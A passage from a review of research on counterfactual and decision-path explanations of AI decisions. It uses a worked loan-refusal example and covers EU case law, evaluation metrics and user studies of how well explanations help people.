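Seven years later, the EU's Court of Justice interpreted the right to an explanation more generously in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (Case C-203/22, 2025). A mobile phone operator had refused a customer, known as CK, a contract costing €10 a month because an automated assessment by the credit company Dun & Bradstreet found that she wasn't creditworthy enough. Dun & Bradstreet told her that it had weighted certain socio-demographic data equally, and sent her information suggesting that her credit standing was very good. It declined to disclose more, citing a trade secret.

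The court held that the GDPR gives people in CK's position a genuine right to an explanation, which must cover the procedure and principles "actually applied" to their data. A complex mathematical formula does not meet this requirement, and neither does a detailed description of every step, because it isn't concise and intelligible enough. A company that invokes trade secrets must give the disputed information to the authority or court, which then weighs the interests on both sides.

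The court wrote only that the Austrian court "could, inter alia, find" it sufficiently transparent and intelligible to tell CK how far a variation in her personal data would have led to a different result. A company may therefore explain a decision with counterfactuals but doesn't have to, and the Austrian court must decide whether they are enough. CK must also be able to understand which of her data the system used.

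A single counterfactual may fall short of this. "With an income of 44 you would have got the loan" covers only one change to one fact, so it tells the applicant nothing about the effect of her debt. Still, CDBF's *The credit scoring company must not disclose its algorithm*, a Swiss legal commentary, calls information about data variation a good method and cites Wachter and colleagues. It adds that the ruling could matter for Article 86 of the EU's AI Act, which concerns explanations of decisions by high-risk AI systems.

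The words "actually applied" also mean that the law requires explanations to be faithful. A company that sent CK a convincing explanation based on factors its system had ignored would presumably violate her right, even if she rated the explanation highly in a survey.

### Eight formulas and the loan file

A lender that wants to give a counterfactual has to choose one. Take two candidates for the refused loan:

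- Option A raises income from 30 to 44.
- Option B raises income from 30 to 34 and cuts debt from 12 to 7.

Both bring the score to exactly 0, so the applicant would get the loan either way. Researchers could compare the options with these formulas:

| Formula | What it computes | Better result |
|---|---|---|
| Validity | Whether the system gives the desired decision for the altered file (for a set of counterfactuals, the share that succeed) | High |
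| Sparsity | The number of features that change | Low |
| Proximity | The total size of the changes | Low |
| Closeness to real data | The average distance from the altered file to the most similar real files | Low |
| Diversity | How unrelated the changed features are to one another | High |
| Oracle score | The system's probability for the desired decision, multiplied by the probability from a second, separately trained model | High |
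| Trust score | The distance to the nearest files with another outcome, divided by the distance to the nearest files with the desired outcome | High |
| Completeness | The share of the importance of the system's main features that belongs to the changed features | High |

To compute proximity, Choudhury and colleagues divide each change by the feature's range, which is the gap between its highest and lowest values in the data. If incomes have a range of 100 and debts a range of 50, the results are:

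- Option A: 14/100 = 0.14
- Option B: 4/100 + 5/50 = 0.04 + 0.10 = 0.14

Options A and B score the same on proximity, but A scores better on sparsity because it changes one feature and B changes two. A person may well find B more achievable, since it requires a 13 per cent rise in income and a repayment of five thousand euros, while A requires a 47 per cent rise in income.

The tie depends on the other applicants in the data. If one applicant with a very large debt widened the range of debts to 100, B's proximity would fall to 0.09 and B would beat A, although nothing had changed about the applicant whose decision is being explained. The median absolute deviation would hardly change.

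Option B also does better on completeness. The drawn pathway for this file shows contributions of 1.5 from income, 1.2 from debt and 1.0 from missed payments. If we treat these as the features' importance, option A covers 1.5/3.7, or 0.41, and option B covers 2.7/3.7, or 0.73. For opaque systems, researchers estimate importance with methods such as SHAP, which divides a prediction among the features.

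Formulas measure closeness to real data to catch suggestions that no real person resembles. *NICE* (2021) gives the example of telling a loan applicant to wait until the age of 140, which scores very well on sparsity because it changes only one feature. *CEL* (2026), a library and benchmark for counterfactual methods, estimates how likely the altered file is, given the data, and calls the result "plausibility", without asking readers to judge it.

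The oracle and trust scores measure how secure the new decision is. If the lender's model gives approval a probability of 0.6 and a second model gives 0.5, the oracle score is 0.30. If the altered file lies 0.02 from the nearest approved applicants and 0.06 from the nearest refused ones, the trust score, which does not measure human trust, is 3.

These scores tend to conflict with proximity. The smallest change that reverses a decision leaves the applicant right at the threshold, as options A and B do, and a slightly different model might refuse her there. According to earlier research cited in *NICE*, sparse or nearby counterfactuals may stop working when the model changes. An applicant who raised her income to exactly 44 could still be refused if the lender had retrained its system in the meantime.

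The direction of a score varies between papers. In *Trustworthy AI in Digital Health* (2026), proximity has a minus sign and sparsity goes up when fewer features change, so higher is better for both. "Diversity" often means how much several counterfactuals for the same person differ. According to *Axiomatic Foundations of Counterfactual Explanations* (2026), generators differ mainly in what they treat as "closest", since some minimise the number of changed features and others the total change.

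### Which changes people would choose

Choudhury and colleagues tested whether people prefer the option with the better score. In a pilot, 20 online workers saw 20 refused loan applications, each with two counterfactuals, and chose the one they found more acceptable. In each pair, one option had better plain proximity, and the other had better proximity after the researchers weighted each feature by how hard they thought it was to change.

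Participants' choices matched plain proximity in 63.81 per cent of cases and sparsity in 69.51 per cent, both better than the 50 per cent expected by chance. The researchers' own weights matched only 36.29 per cent, because participants disagreed with those weights and with each other. For example, two participants who ranked the features they would change put the loan amount at opposite ends of their lists.

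The main study therefore estimated weights for each person. The 41 participants first chose between 25 pairs of options, and the researchers used these choices to work out how hard each person considered each kind of change. In a second session, participants chose between new pairs in which plain proximity and their personal weights favoured different options, and they picked the one with the better personal score 80.2 per cent of the time. Many participants came through a university's mailing lists and the researchers' own contacts, and none had to carry out the change they chose, so the exact percentages may not hold for real borrowers.

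Personal weights would break the tie in the loan file. If the applicant considers a change in income three times as hard as a change in debt, option A's proximity becomes 3 × 0.14, or 0.42, and option B's becomes 3 × 0.04 + 0.10, or 0.22. Weights alone don't account for some participants' choices, because they chose an option only when the other required a change they ruled out. Choudhury and colleagues therefore added limits on how much change a person would accept in each feature, and their combined formula predicted 84.37 per cent of choices.

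The sparsest explanation may tell people too little. In *An Empirical Investigation of Users’ Assessment of XAI Explanations*, Liedeker, Düsing and colleagues (2024) showed 280 people explanations of credit decisions that mentioned one, two or three features. About 35 per cent found explanations with one feature detailed enough, compared with 50 per cent for two features and 60 per cent for three. Explanations with two features were the easiest to understand.

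These figures combine counterfactuals with two other types of explanation. The most complex type, which adds an "even if" clause, appears in the results only with two or three features. People found it more detailed than the others, so some of the increase may come from the type of explanation rather than the number of features. For ordinary counterfactuals, understandability hardly depended on the number of features.

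In *Evaluating the Practicality of Counterfactual Explanations* (2022), Spreitzer, Haned and van der Linden compared two programs that generate counterfactuals. One used Wachter and colleagues' original method, which looks only for the nearest file with a different outcome. The other, called CARE, also looks for changes that resemble real data and fit together, and it lets users rule out some changes. Spreitzer and colleagues ruled out any change to race or gender and any decrease in age.

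Participants read about "Charlie", for whom a model had predicted either an income below 50,000 a year or a failed course. Of the 135 respondents, 113 preferred CARE's explanation and 22 the original method's. But CARE offered five suggestions and the original method only one, and everyone saw CARE's first. The respondents were also a convenience sample (people the researchers could easily reach).

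CARE's advantage depended on the data. For the student predictions, it got significantly better ratings on every question. For the income predictions, the ratings differed significantly only on the number and variety of suggestions, which the study had made unequal from the start. Spreitzer and colleagues think age may be part of the reason. The original method often changed only age, suggesting that low earners get older, which happens by itself, or that failing students get younger, which is impossible. Both suggestions have a sparsity of 1.

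In one question, Spreitzer and colleagues asked respondents whether the suggestions made sense as a way to change the outcome. They label the answers "truthful", but the respondents couldn't run the model, so the answers are another measure of plausibility.

### Seven formulas against 167 raters

The most direct comparison of formulas and ratings dates from March 2026. The researchers used a single program to generate counterfactuals for three datasets labelled MUS, OBE and HRT, presumably mushrooms, obesity and heart disease. They selected 85 counterfactuals that reflected the spread of formula scores, with 30 each from MUS and OBE and 25 from HRT. Then 167 people recruited through Prolific rated 12 explanations each, so each explanation received about 24 sets of ratings.

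The survey used the same five questions as Liedeker and colleagues' credit study. People judged whether the model's prediction was accurate and whether the explanation was understandable, plausible, sufficiently detailed and satisfying. As in CounterEval, the answers tended to rise and fall together. Cronbach's alpha was 0.88, and a single dimension accounted for 74.1 per cent of the variance, so the researchers averaged the five answers into an overall quality score.

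They compared the ratings with every formula in the table above except validity. Across all 85 explanations, only the trust score correlated significantly with overall quality (r = 0.307, p = 0.004). It accounted for roughly 9 per cent of the variation in quality (0.307 squared). The other correlations were all between −0.1 and 0.1.

The correlations within individual datasets were stronger but inconsistent. In MUS, sparsity, proximity, closeness and diversity had negative correlations with overall quality, satisfaction and sufficiency of detail, between −0.38 and −0.64. In OBE, diversity, the trust score and completeness had positive correlations with several ratings, between 0.37 and 0.52. HRT had no significant correlations. Opposite correlations, like those for diversity in MUS and OBE, can cancel out when researchers pool the data, so the near-zero overall figures may hide real relationships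 within a dataset. But a formula cannot replace human raters if its correlation with their ratings changes sign between datasets.

The direction of all these correlations is uncertain. People answered on a scale from 1 (definitely yes) to 4 (definitely no), so a lower number is a better rating. The researchers don't mention reversing the scale when describing how they combined the answers, and the averages they report seem to be in the original direction. Understandability has the lowest average, 1.87. On a reversed scale, it would be the worst-rated quality, which would be odd because most people in the earlier credit study found the explanations understandable.

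If the correlations use the same numbers, people gave explanations with a higher trust score *worse* ratings. The researchers interpret their results as if higher numbers were better, concluding, for example, that people in MUS preferred fewer and smaller changes. They may have reversed the scale for this part of the analysis, but their reading would also mean that people found explanations with fewer changes more detailed. The opposite seems more natural and would fit the credit study. In OBE, however, an unreversed scale would mean that people disliked changes to the features that mattered most to the model, which is also strange. The strength of each correlation is the same either way, so the finding that the formulas are poor predictors still holds, but the correlations are not reliable evidence of whether people like short counterfactuals.

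The researchers also tested whether several formulas together could predict the ratings. They tried all 127 combinations with five kinds of statistical model and calculated R² on explanations that weren't used to train the model. An R² of 1 is a perfect prediction, and 0 is no better than always guessing the average rating. Linear models averaged −1.253, so their squared errors were more than twice as large as those from guessing the average. Random forests, which combine many decision trees, did best but still averaged −0.474.

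In the researchers' most detailed example, satisfaction in HRT, random forests beat guessing with 95 of the 127 combinations of formulas. The best combination used three formulas and reached 0.33. That figure overstates how well the method works, because the best result from 127 attempts on 25 explanations is partly due to luck. Using more than three or four formulas made the predictions worse.

With so few explanations, the models were likely to fail even if the formulas contained useful information. A model for HRT had only about 20 explanations to learn from at a time. Having many raters doesn't help much, because each explanation contributes only one average rating. According to the researchers, each dataset was large enough to detect a correlation of 0.5 with a probability of 80 per cent. For all 85 explanations together, the same calculation gives about 0.3 as the smallest correlation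 they could detect with that probability. To detect a combination of seven formulas that explained 15 per cent of the variance, they would have needed about 89 explanations per dataset.

Disagreement among raters also weakens correlations. If the average ratings had a reliability of 0.73, as in the earlier example with 24 raters, even a formula that perfectly captured people's shared opinion would correlate with those averages at only about 0.85, the square root of 0.73. A good formula could still show a strong correlation. The study gives fairly strong evidence that none of the seven formulas can replace raters across different subjects, but it can't rule out modest relationships.

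### What raters cannot check

A formula can be useful even if it correlates weakly with human ratings, because ratings measure plausibility and some formulas measure things a reader can't know.

Validity is the clearest case. Suppose the lender tells the applicant that an income of 40 would have been enough. This is false, since the score would be 2.0 − 1.2 − 1.0 = −0.2 and the lender would refuse again. But it sounds at least as reasonable as 44, and raters might like it better because it is easier to achieve. It also has better proximity than option A (0.10 instead of 0.14) and the same sparsity. Only someone with access to the system can check whether it is true, as with the insulin levels in CounterEval's diabetes scenario.

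Formulas are also cheaper than human ratings. The 2026 study paid each participant £2.75, or about £460 in total, which is more than £5 per explanation before any other costs. A developer comparing ten programs on thousands of loan files can't pay for that every time the software changes. A computer can score all the files in an afternoon and gives the same result each time, so developers can see whether a new version has improved. It makes sense to discard invalid counterfactuals automatically, along with those that resemble no real person, and to ask people about the rest, since formulas can't determine whether a higher income or a smaller debt is the better advice for a particular applicant.

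Validity covers only what a counterfactual states. When Wachter and colleagues generated counterfactuals for two black law students, the program changed both their exam scores and their race, from black to white, which showed that the network's predictions depended on race. They warn that race may still have influenced a decision even if the counterfactual leaves it unchanged, just as the name on the loan file can matter when the counterfactual mentions only income.

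## Experiments on whether counterfactuals help people predict and decide

Ratings and formulas don't measure whether a counterfactual helps people do a task. To test this, researchers give all participants the same task but show explanations to only some of them. Participants may have to predict what the system will do, and their answers are checked against its actual output. Or they may have to decide something themselves, such as whether an applicant will repay a loan. The right answer then depends on whether the applicant actually repays, which the system can also get wrong.

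The benefit of an explanation is the accuracy of the group that saw it minus the accuracy of the group that didn't. Suppose two groups of 40 people predict the lender's decisions on 20 loan files, half of which the lender approves. People who have seen counterfactuals get 13 right on average (65 per cent), and the others get 12 (60 per cent), so the benefit is 5 percentage points. Without the second group, researchers might compare 65 per cent with the 50 per cent expected from guessing and overstate the benefit as 15 points.

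A gap of this size can also arise by chance. If individual scores within each group have a standard deviation of 10 points, the difference between the two averages has a standard error of 10 × √(1/40 + 1/40), or about 2.2 points. The usual threshold for statistical significance is roughly twice the standard error, so a benefit of 5 points passes it. With 15 people per group, the standard error would be 3.7 points and the same benefit would fall short of the threshold.

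### Predicting who is over the limit

Warren, Keane and Byrne (2022), in *Features of Explainability*, asked 127 people to predict the output of a simulated app that judges whether someone has drunk too much to drive. The app applied a standard formula to five facts: units of alcohol, body weight, drinking time, gender, and whether the person had a full stomach. Participants first judged 40 training cases and saw the correct answer after each one. One group read a counterfactual with the answer, for example that John would have been under the limit with 3 units instead of 4. Another group read a causal explanation ("John is over the limit because he drank 4 units"), and a control group read only that John was over the limit. Everyone then judged 40 new cases without explanations or feedback.

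Over both phases, the counterfactual group got 63.6 per cent right, the causal group 61.4 per cent and the control group 59.0 per cent. The counterfactual group beat the control group by 4.6 points, or just under two more correct answers in 40. This difference was statistically significant, but the causal group did not differ significantly from either of the others. The order makes sense because readers can work out from the counterfactual that John's limit is between 3 and 4 units, but can't work out from the causal explanation how much less he should have drunk.

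Satisfaction followed a different order. On the Explanation Satisfaction Scale, counterfactuals scored 27.8 out of 40, the control group's plain descriptions 25.9 and causal explanations 22.8. Only the gap between counterfactual and causal explanations was significant, and the trust ratings showed the same pattern. Judged by these ratings alone, counterfactuals would have seemed clearly better than causal explanations, although people predicted the app's decisions about equally well with both.

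Participants also improved between the phases on cases that depended on gender or a full stomach, but not on those that depended on units, weight or time. The pattern was the same whichever explanation they had read. Features with only two possible values may be easier to learn, which would be a problem for lenders, whose explanations mostly concern amounts of money.

### Feeding aliens

Most people already have ideas about alcohol. To rule out prior knowledge, *Let's go to the Alien Zoo* (Kuhl, Artelt and Hammer, 2023) uses a game in which players feed a pack of aliens with up to six leaves from each of five plants. The pack grows or shrinks depending on how good the mixture is. After every second round, players see a summary of their choices. One group also sees counterfactuals, mixtures that would have worked better.

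In the first experiment, with 39 people in the final analysis, three plants mattered. The second plant made the pack grow only if players also chose one or two leaves of the fourth and at least four of the fifth. After 12 rounds, everyone in the group without counterfactuals had two aliens, the smallest number the game allows. The group with counterfactuals was significantly ahead from round 9. In a second experiment with 43 people, only two plants mattered. Some players without counterfactuals improved this time, but the group with counterfactuals was significantly ahead from round 5.

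The control group failed partly because the first experiment was difficult. A random mixture meets the conditions on the fourth and fifth plants only 12 per cent of the time (2/7 × 3/7), compared with 29 per cent for the single condition in the second experiment.

Here, the ratings agreed with performance. In the first experiment, players with counterfactuals rated the feedback 3.7 out of 5 for helpfulness, while the others rated it 1.8. In the second, the ratings were 4.7 and 3.7. But players gave these ratings after seeing how well their pack did, so they may partly have been rating their own success.

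Larger packs don't necessarily mean that players understood more, because a counterfactual in this game is a better answer that they can copy. Kuhl and colleagues also asked players which plants had mattered. In the first experiment, players with counterfactuals classified 3.0 of the five plants correctly, compared with 1.9 for the others. In the second, the scores were 3.2 and 3.0, not a significant difference, even though one group had much larger packs.

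Kuhl, Artelt and Hammer (2022) also used the game to compare two kinds of counterfactual in *Keep Your Friends Close and Your Counterfactuals Closer*. One group saw the nearest better mixture, and another saw a more realistic one, which had to appear in the data used to train the system. Players who saw the nearest mixtures had larger packs in the last two of the 12 rounds, although the researchers had expected the realistic ones to help more. The two groups rated the feedback almost equally helpful (3.7 and 3.6).

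The nearest counterfactuals may have helped more because small changes are easier to learn from and participants had no idea what a realistic alien diet looks like. Loan applicants have some idea of a realistic income, so the result may not apply to them. The researchers also excluded 16 of the 50 people who saw realistic counterfactuals but only 10 of the 50 who saw the nearest ones, mostly for careless answers, and this could account for part of the difference.

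In another game-like study, *The role of user feedback in enhancing understanding and trust*, counterfactuals based on users' own feedback improved performance, understanding, satisfaction and trust. Participants also followed them more often than counterfactuals from DiCE, a widely used program for generating varied counterfactuals. The analysis covered 70 of the 101 participants.

### Exploring more without learning more

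People might learn more from counterfactuals if they can choose which ones to see. In *Counterfactual explanations with varying parameter control* (2026), Kölmel, Becker and colleagues gave 64 students half an hour to work out how a system classified cases with five features labelled A to E. Only A, B and C affected the result. Every student could request as many sets of ten counterfactuals as they liked. One group could also use sliders to make changes to a feature more or less likely, or to exclude it. The computer set the sliders at random for a second group, and they stayed fixed for a third.

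Students with control explored about twice as much as those with fixed sliders, counting the cases they selected and the sets they requested. But they scored 7.4 out of 10 for objective understanding, compared with 7.7 in each of the other groups, and satisfaction hardly differed either. Control was also more frustrating and took more mental effort than fixed sliders. Students with fixed sliders were the most likely to say they understood the algorithm, although they understood it no better.

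With about 21 students per group, the experiment could have missed anything but a large difference. It also had no group without counterfactuals, so it can't measure their benefit directly. Still, the students clearly learned something, since they appear to have predicted about 79 per cent of the system's decisions on new cases, where guessing would give 50 per cent. Kölmel and colleagues report an average above 2 for a task with only two questions, so the 79 per cent figure assumes that they swapped two rows of their results. All ten cases in the exercise had the same predicted result, so the students could hardly have learned what reverses it except from the counterfactuals.

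### When the advice is sometimes wrong

In these experiments, learning how the system worked could only help people. But advice on a diagnosis or a loan can be wrong, so a good explanation should help people accept advice when it is right and reject it when it is wrong, which is called calibrated reliance. The review *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026) therefore lists over-reliance and under-reliance as measures alongside accuracy. Accuracy alone can mislead because an explanation that makes people accept all advice will raise their accuracy as long as the advice is usually right.

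Silva, Schrum and colleagues (2022), in *Explainable Artificial Intelligence*, tested this with 286 people, comparing seven kinds of explanation, including counterfactuals and decision trees, with no explanation. Participants answered 14 common-sense questions about imaginary people with the help of a virtual agent, which gave wrong advice on five of the questions. The researchers wrote the explanations themselves, and those for wrong advice supported the wrong answer. They told participants that a different agent was advising them each time, so nobody could learn one agent's weaknesses.

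People rated counterfactuals as significantly more explanatory than no explanation, scoring them 177 against 158 out of 210 on a 30-item questionnaire. But accuracy, trust and acceptance of advice did not differ significantly between the eight conditions. Across all participants, the questionnaire score correlated at 0.56 with trust but only 0.15 with accuracy. With about 36 people per condition and only 14 questions each, the study was probably too small to detect a benefit as small as the one in the drink-driving experiment. Still, the results show that people can clearly prefer an explanation without gaining much from it.

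More recent evidence also suggests that explanations make people more willing to accept advice without making them better at spotting mistakes. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), adding written explanations (not counterfactuals) raised acceptance of correct advice from 69.9 to 74.6 per cent. When the advice was wrong, participants overrode it in 40.0 per cent of cases without explanations and 37.7 per cent with them, not a significant difference. At these rates, explanations would increase the share of correct decisions by 3.3 percentage points if the advice were right 80 per cent of the time, and by 1.2 points if it were right half the time.

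Röber, Goedhart and colleagues (2026), in *Improving understanding and trust in AI*, asked 236 people to estimate house prices with the help of an AI system. One group saw ordinary counterfactuals, one saw interval counterfactuals, which give a range for each feature, one saw the importance of each feature, and one saw no explanation. For the refused loan, an interval counterfactual could be "an income of 50 to 60 with a debt of 8 to 15", since even the worst combination in those ranges brings the score to 0.

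Only the interval group estimated prices significantly better than the group without explanations. Ordinary counterfactuals came close (p = 0.079), and the explanation types did not differ significantly from one another, so the paper's claim that intervals are clearly superior is too strong. When participants later had to predict the AI's estimates, the groups did not differ significantly. People who had seen intervals were more likely to let the AI estimate a price for them. This was often sensible, because people tended to make larger errors on their own, but their choice doesn't show that they knew when the AI was wrong.

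### Where ratings and performance part

| Comparison | Performance | Ratings |
|---|---|---|
| Counterfactual or plain description (Warren and colleagues) | 4.6 points higher with counterfactuals | No clear difference |
| Counterfactual or causal explanation (Warren and colleagues) | No clear difference | Counterfactuals higher |
| Counterfactual or no explanation (Silva and colleagues) | No clear difference | Counterfactuals higher |
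| Counterfactual or no explanation, Alien Zoo (Kuhl and colleagues) | Larger packs with counterfactuals | Counterfactuals higher |
| Nearest or realistic counterfactual, Alien Zoo (Kuhl and colleagues) | Larger packs with the nearest in the last two rounds | No clear difference |
| Control over counterfactuals or fixed settings (Kölmel and colleagues) | No clear difference | No clear difference in satisfaction |

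"No clear difference" means that the result was not statistically significant, and studies with groups this small could easily miss a real difference. Even so, ratings and performance both favoured the same explanation in only one row. The benefit was also easiest to see there, because players without counterfactuals could watch their aliens disappear. People are unlikely to notice two extra correct answers in 40, especially since each participant saw only one kind of explanation. Ratings may therefore reflect large benefits but not small ones, along with qualities that don't affect performance.

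### What an ideal user could gain

An explanation may fail to help people because it contains nothing useful or because they don't use what it contains. Guo, Ustun and Hullman (2025), in *Explanations are a Means to an End*, use decision theory to tell these cases apart. They imagine an ideal user who knows how often each outcome occurs with each piece of information and always makes the best decision given that knowledge. They calculate how well this user would do with different information and compare that with how well real people do.

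Suppose loan officers have to judge which applicants will repay, and 60 per cent do. The ideal user who knows nothing else predicts repayment every time and is right 60 per cent of the time. With the whole file, the ideal user is right 80 per cent of the time, so no information in the file can add more than 20 points. Two invented explanations might then give these results:

| Percentage of correct decisions | Explanation 1 | Explanation 2 |
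|---|---|---|
| Ideal user who sees only the officers' unaided decisions | 70 | 70 |
| Ideal user who sees those decisions and the explanation | 78 | 70 |
| Real officers without the explanation | 70 | 70 |
| Real officers with the explanation | 71 | 71 |

An ordinary experiment would report the same 1-point benefit for both explanations. But explanation 1 contains 8 points' worth of information that the officers lacked, and they gained only 1 point from it, so training or a clearer display might help. Explanation 2 contains only information they had already taken into account, but it could still help by drawing their attention to something in the file, where 10 points remain to be gained.

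Guo and colleagues also prove that an ideal user who has the whole file and the system's prediction gains nothing from an explanation, because a program computed the explanation from those two things. Explanations can therefore help only people who don't fully use the information they have. That includes everyone, but the benefit depends as much on the reader as on the explanation.

They applied the method to two earlier experiments. In one, people had to spot fake hotel reviews, which they did poorly without help. Highlighting the words that mattered to the AI raised their accuracy by 10 points, and showing similar reviews raised it by 8. Highlighting random words also raised it by 7, so much of the benefit may not have come from the content of the explanations. In the other experiment, people judged whether product reviews were positive. Explanations changed their accuracy by between −2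 and +1 points because, according to the calculations, they contained almost nothing that people's unaided decisions didn't already reflect. Researchers could have calculated this before testing any explanations on people.

Counterfactuals appear only in a computed medical example about whether to perform a biopsy. The counterfactual was the most similar patient for whom the system had made a different prediction. On its own, it gave the ideal user more information about the disease than two common methods of scoring feature importance. But none of the explanations added much to the doctors' decisions, which the researchers had simulated by applying rules to radiology reports.

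The method fits decision support better than learning, because its ideal user already knows how features relate to outcomes, while players in the Alien Zoo have to discover this. The drink-driving experiment still allows a rough comparison. Someone who knew the app's formula would get every case right, so the control group had 41 points left to gain. Counterfactuals raised scores by 4.6 points.

### From laboratory tasks to real decisions

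Kuhl and colleagues warn that their Alien Zoo results may not carry over to other tasks, subjects or users. A refused applicant, like a player in the Alien Zoo, wants to know what the system will accept. But the players received feedback every two rounds, and in the harder experiment their advantage became significant only after four sets of counterfactuals. An applicant may get one counterfactual and not find out for months whether it worked.

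A loan officer or doctor needs to know when the system is wrong, and learning to predict its output doesn't reveal that. Professionals may also respond differently from the students and online workers in these experiments. *AI Knows Best?* (2025) cites earlier research suggesting that non-experts are more likely to rely on AI too much. In a study by Bhattacharya and colleagues, 70 healthcare professionals used explanations to improve a prediction system's training data. *Beyond Proxy Metrics* (Kenny, Amoukou and Bewley, 2026) reports that the professionals did best with a display that combined information about the data and the model. The study compared three explanation displays with one another, so it doesn't show how the professionals would have done with no explanation.

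Experts' time is expensive, and Kenny and colleagues tried using 14 language models as substitute participants in five earlier studies, including this one and the drink-driving experiment. They tested only whether the models ranked the explanations in the same order as people had. A model can be wrong about every score and still get the order right if its errors are similar for each explanation. For the healthcare study, 12 of the 14 models leaned towards the human order, but the agreement was statistically clear for only five. The order is harder to reproduce when the gaps between scores are small. In the drink-driving experiment, neighbouring groups were only 2.2 and 2.4 points apart, and a random ranking of three explanations would be right one time in six.

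For advice like the lender's, Kenny and colleagues propose a measure that comes closer to what an applicant needs. It is the average gain across everyone who received the advice, counting those who don't follow it as zero. Suppose a loan is worth €1,000 to each applicant. If 10 in 100 manage to raise their income to 44, that advice is worth €100 per person. If 40 in 100 manage the smaller rise in income and pay off some debt, that advice is worth €400 per person. The false advice about an income of 40 would be worth nothing, however many people followed it.

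## Experiments with decision paths drawn as trees and graphs

A counterfactual shows an applicant one way the decision she got could have been different. She should be able to work out many alternatives from a drawn pathway, because it covers the steps of the decision, provided the drawing matches the system. How well it matches depends on where the drawing came from.

Suppose the lender drops its formula and decides loans with this tree:

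```
2 or more missed payments?
 |
 +-- yes: income of 50 or more?
 |          +-- yes: approve
 |          +-- no:  refuse
 |
 +-- no:  debt above 15?
            +-- yes: refuse
            +-- no:  approve
```

The applicant with an income of 30, a debt of 12 and 2 missed payments goes down the "yes" branch and then the "no" branch, so the lender refuses the loan. Those two comparisons are the system's whole computation, so she can see that her debt played no part and that she would have got the loan with one fewer missed payment.

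Now suppose the lender still uses the formula, and an engineer has fitted the tree to imitate it, making it what researchers call a surrogate. The tree gives the right result for this applicant and her path looks exactly the same, but the path no longer shows what would have happened if her details had been different. Using the formula, the lender would still have refused her with one fewer missed payment.

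A graph of a language model's reasoning is usually even further from the computation. The model writes a text, then another model (or the same one) splits it into statements and draws lines between those that seem to support each other. A graph of the loan model's chain of thought would have boxes for the income, the debt ratio and the refusal, but none for the name on the file, because the text doesn't mention it.

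Even the reasoning text shown to users may be condensed. *When the Chain Breaks* (Chen, Sritharan and colleagues, 2026) reports that in March 2026, the apps from OpenAI, Google, Anthropic and xAI showed only summaries of a model's reasoning, while those from DeepSeek, Qwen and Mistral showed the raw text.

### Reading a tree and remembering it

In *Rules or Weights?*, Rawshan, Wang and Lim (2026) explained two neural networks with trees and with lists of weights, like the lender's 0.05 for each thousand of income, and compared the two kinds of explanation. One network graded wines from chemical measurements, and the other classified mushrooms as edible or poisonous. The trees and the weights were both surrogates, and the researchers chose cases so that each kind agreed with the network 90 per cent of the time.

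The research began with 24 students thinking aloud. With the tree in view, the students started at the top, compared a value with the threshold, took the matching branch and repeated this until they reached a result. When the tree was hidden, they tried to do the same from memory, and some recalled the wrong attribute or number. The students also had to change one attribute so that the network would reverse its decision. Some moved a value across the threshold at the top of the tree, others across the last threshold before the result, and some just repeated a change they had made in an earlier case.

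In the main experiment, 340 people from Prolific predicted the network's decision in 40 cases and then tried to reverse it in 40 more. They could see the explanation in only some of the cases. People given the tree correctly predicted 78.7 per cent of the mushroom decisions and 74.8 per cent of the wine decisions when they could see it, and 63.9 per cent of both from memory. People given weights did about equally well whether or not they could see them.

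Neither trees nor weights led to better accuracy overall. For wines, people who worked from memory did better with weights (72.3 per cent) than with trees. For mushrooms, people with the explanation in view did better with trees than with weights (65.6 per cent). Rawshan and colleagues suggest that the mushroom tree was easier because it was slightly smaller, and that a plain sum of weights suits the mushroom data less well. The drop in accuracy when people work from memory matters more for a loan officer who has to judge many files than for an applicant who gets a tree in a letter and can keep it in front of her.

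Anyone who followed the tree without error would have matched the network about 90 per cent of the time. Readers fell 11 to 15 percentage points short of that, even with the drawing in view. The general public would probably do worse, since these readers had all passed a comprehension test that another 300 recruits failed.

Reversing a decision was harder. For wines, 26.8 per cent of the changes made by people with trees reversed the decision, compared with 43.6 per cent for people with weights. For mushrooms, the formats did not differ significantly. To find out why people failed, the researchers built CoXAM, a computer model of a reader with limited memory and several possible strategies, and fitted it to each participant. According to this model, people with trees reused an earlier change in about 43 per cent of cases. When they used a threshold from the tree, crossing it often failed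 to change the network's decision. In the simulation, larger changes worked more often.

This is the same problem as with the missed payment. A surrogate tree can agree with a system on nine decisions out of ten and still put the boundary in the wrong place. A reader who applies the tree correctly then gets a false counterfactual. CoXAM's accuracy correlated with people's at 0.91 for predictions but only 0.72 for reversals, so its account of the failures is tentative. Every group in the experiment also saw an explanation, so it can't measure how much either format helped.

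### Three displays of the same rules

Some people would rather not see the decision path. In *Enhancing the Interpretability of Rule-Based Explanations through Information Retrieval*, Umbrico, Coraci and colleagues (2025) worked with a system that estimates a breast cancer patient's risk of arm lymphedema, a swelling that can follow radiotherapy. The system has 301 rules, several of which apply to any one patient. Thirty people looked at three displays for each of four patient profiles: the raw rules, a radar chart of the factors that contributed to the risk, and a list of those factors with percentage weights.

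People rated the raw rules significantly lower than the chart and the list on five-point scales for "interpretability" and "usefulness". Ratings for the chart and the list did not differ significantly. AI experts and other participants gave similar ratings, which is a little surprising, since one might expect experts to be comfortable with rules.

Nobody had to answer a question or make a decision using any of the displays. We also can't tell from the ratings whether the weights represent the rules properly, and there is reason to doubt it. Umbrico and colleagues wanted a factor to score high if it occurs in many of the rules that apply to the patient. They inverted a text-search formula that favours rare words, but the result doesn't quite produce the intended ranking.

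Suppose seven rules apply, all equally long and covering equally many patients, and each factor appears at most once per rule. Before the inversion, a factor that occurs in n of the rules gets a value proportional to

n × ln(7/n)

and a lower value means a more relevant factor. A factor in all seven rules gets 0, the best possible value. But a factor in four rules gets 2.24 and a factor in only one rule gets 1.95, so the rarer factor counts as more relevant. A doctor who sees only the chart or the list cannot notice this. She could notice it in the raw rules, the display that people liked least.

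### Finding planted errors

A fairer test of a drawing is whether people can use it to do a task. In *Improving Human Verification of LLM Reasoning through Interactive Explanation Interfaces*, Zhou, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) had 125 students check ten solutions to school maths problems, each with four to seven steps. A language model had planted an error in nine of the solutions, such as a wrong operation, a missing step or an invented fact. Students had to say whether each solution was correct and, if not, which step was wrong.

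Each student saw one of four formats. One was ordinary text. The other three were interactive and presented the same kind of content as text, as lines of simple code, or as a graph in which operations connect boxes for the quantities.

| Format | Solutions judged correctly | Wrong step identified | Seconds per solution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain text | 73.5% | 66.1% | 64.7 |
| Interactive text | 80.6% | 79.3% | 59.5 |
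| Interactive code | 82.5% | 80.1% | 60.1 |
| Interactive graph | 85.6% | 85.2% | 57.9 |

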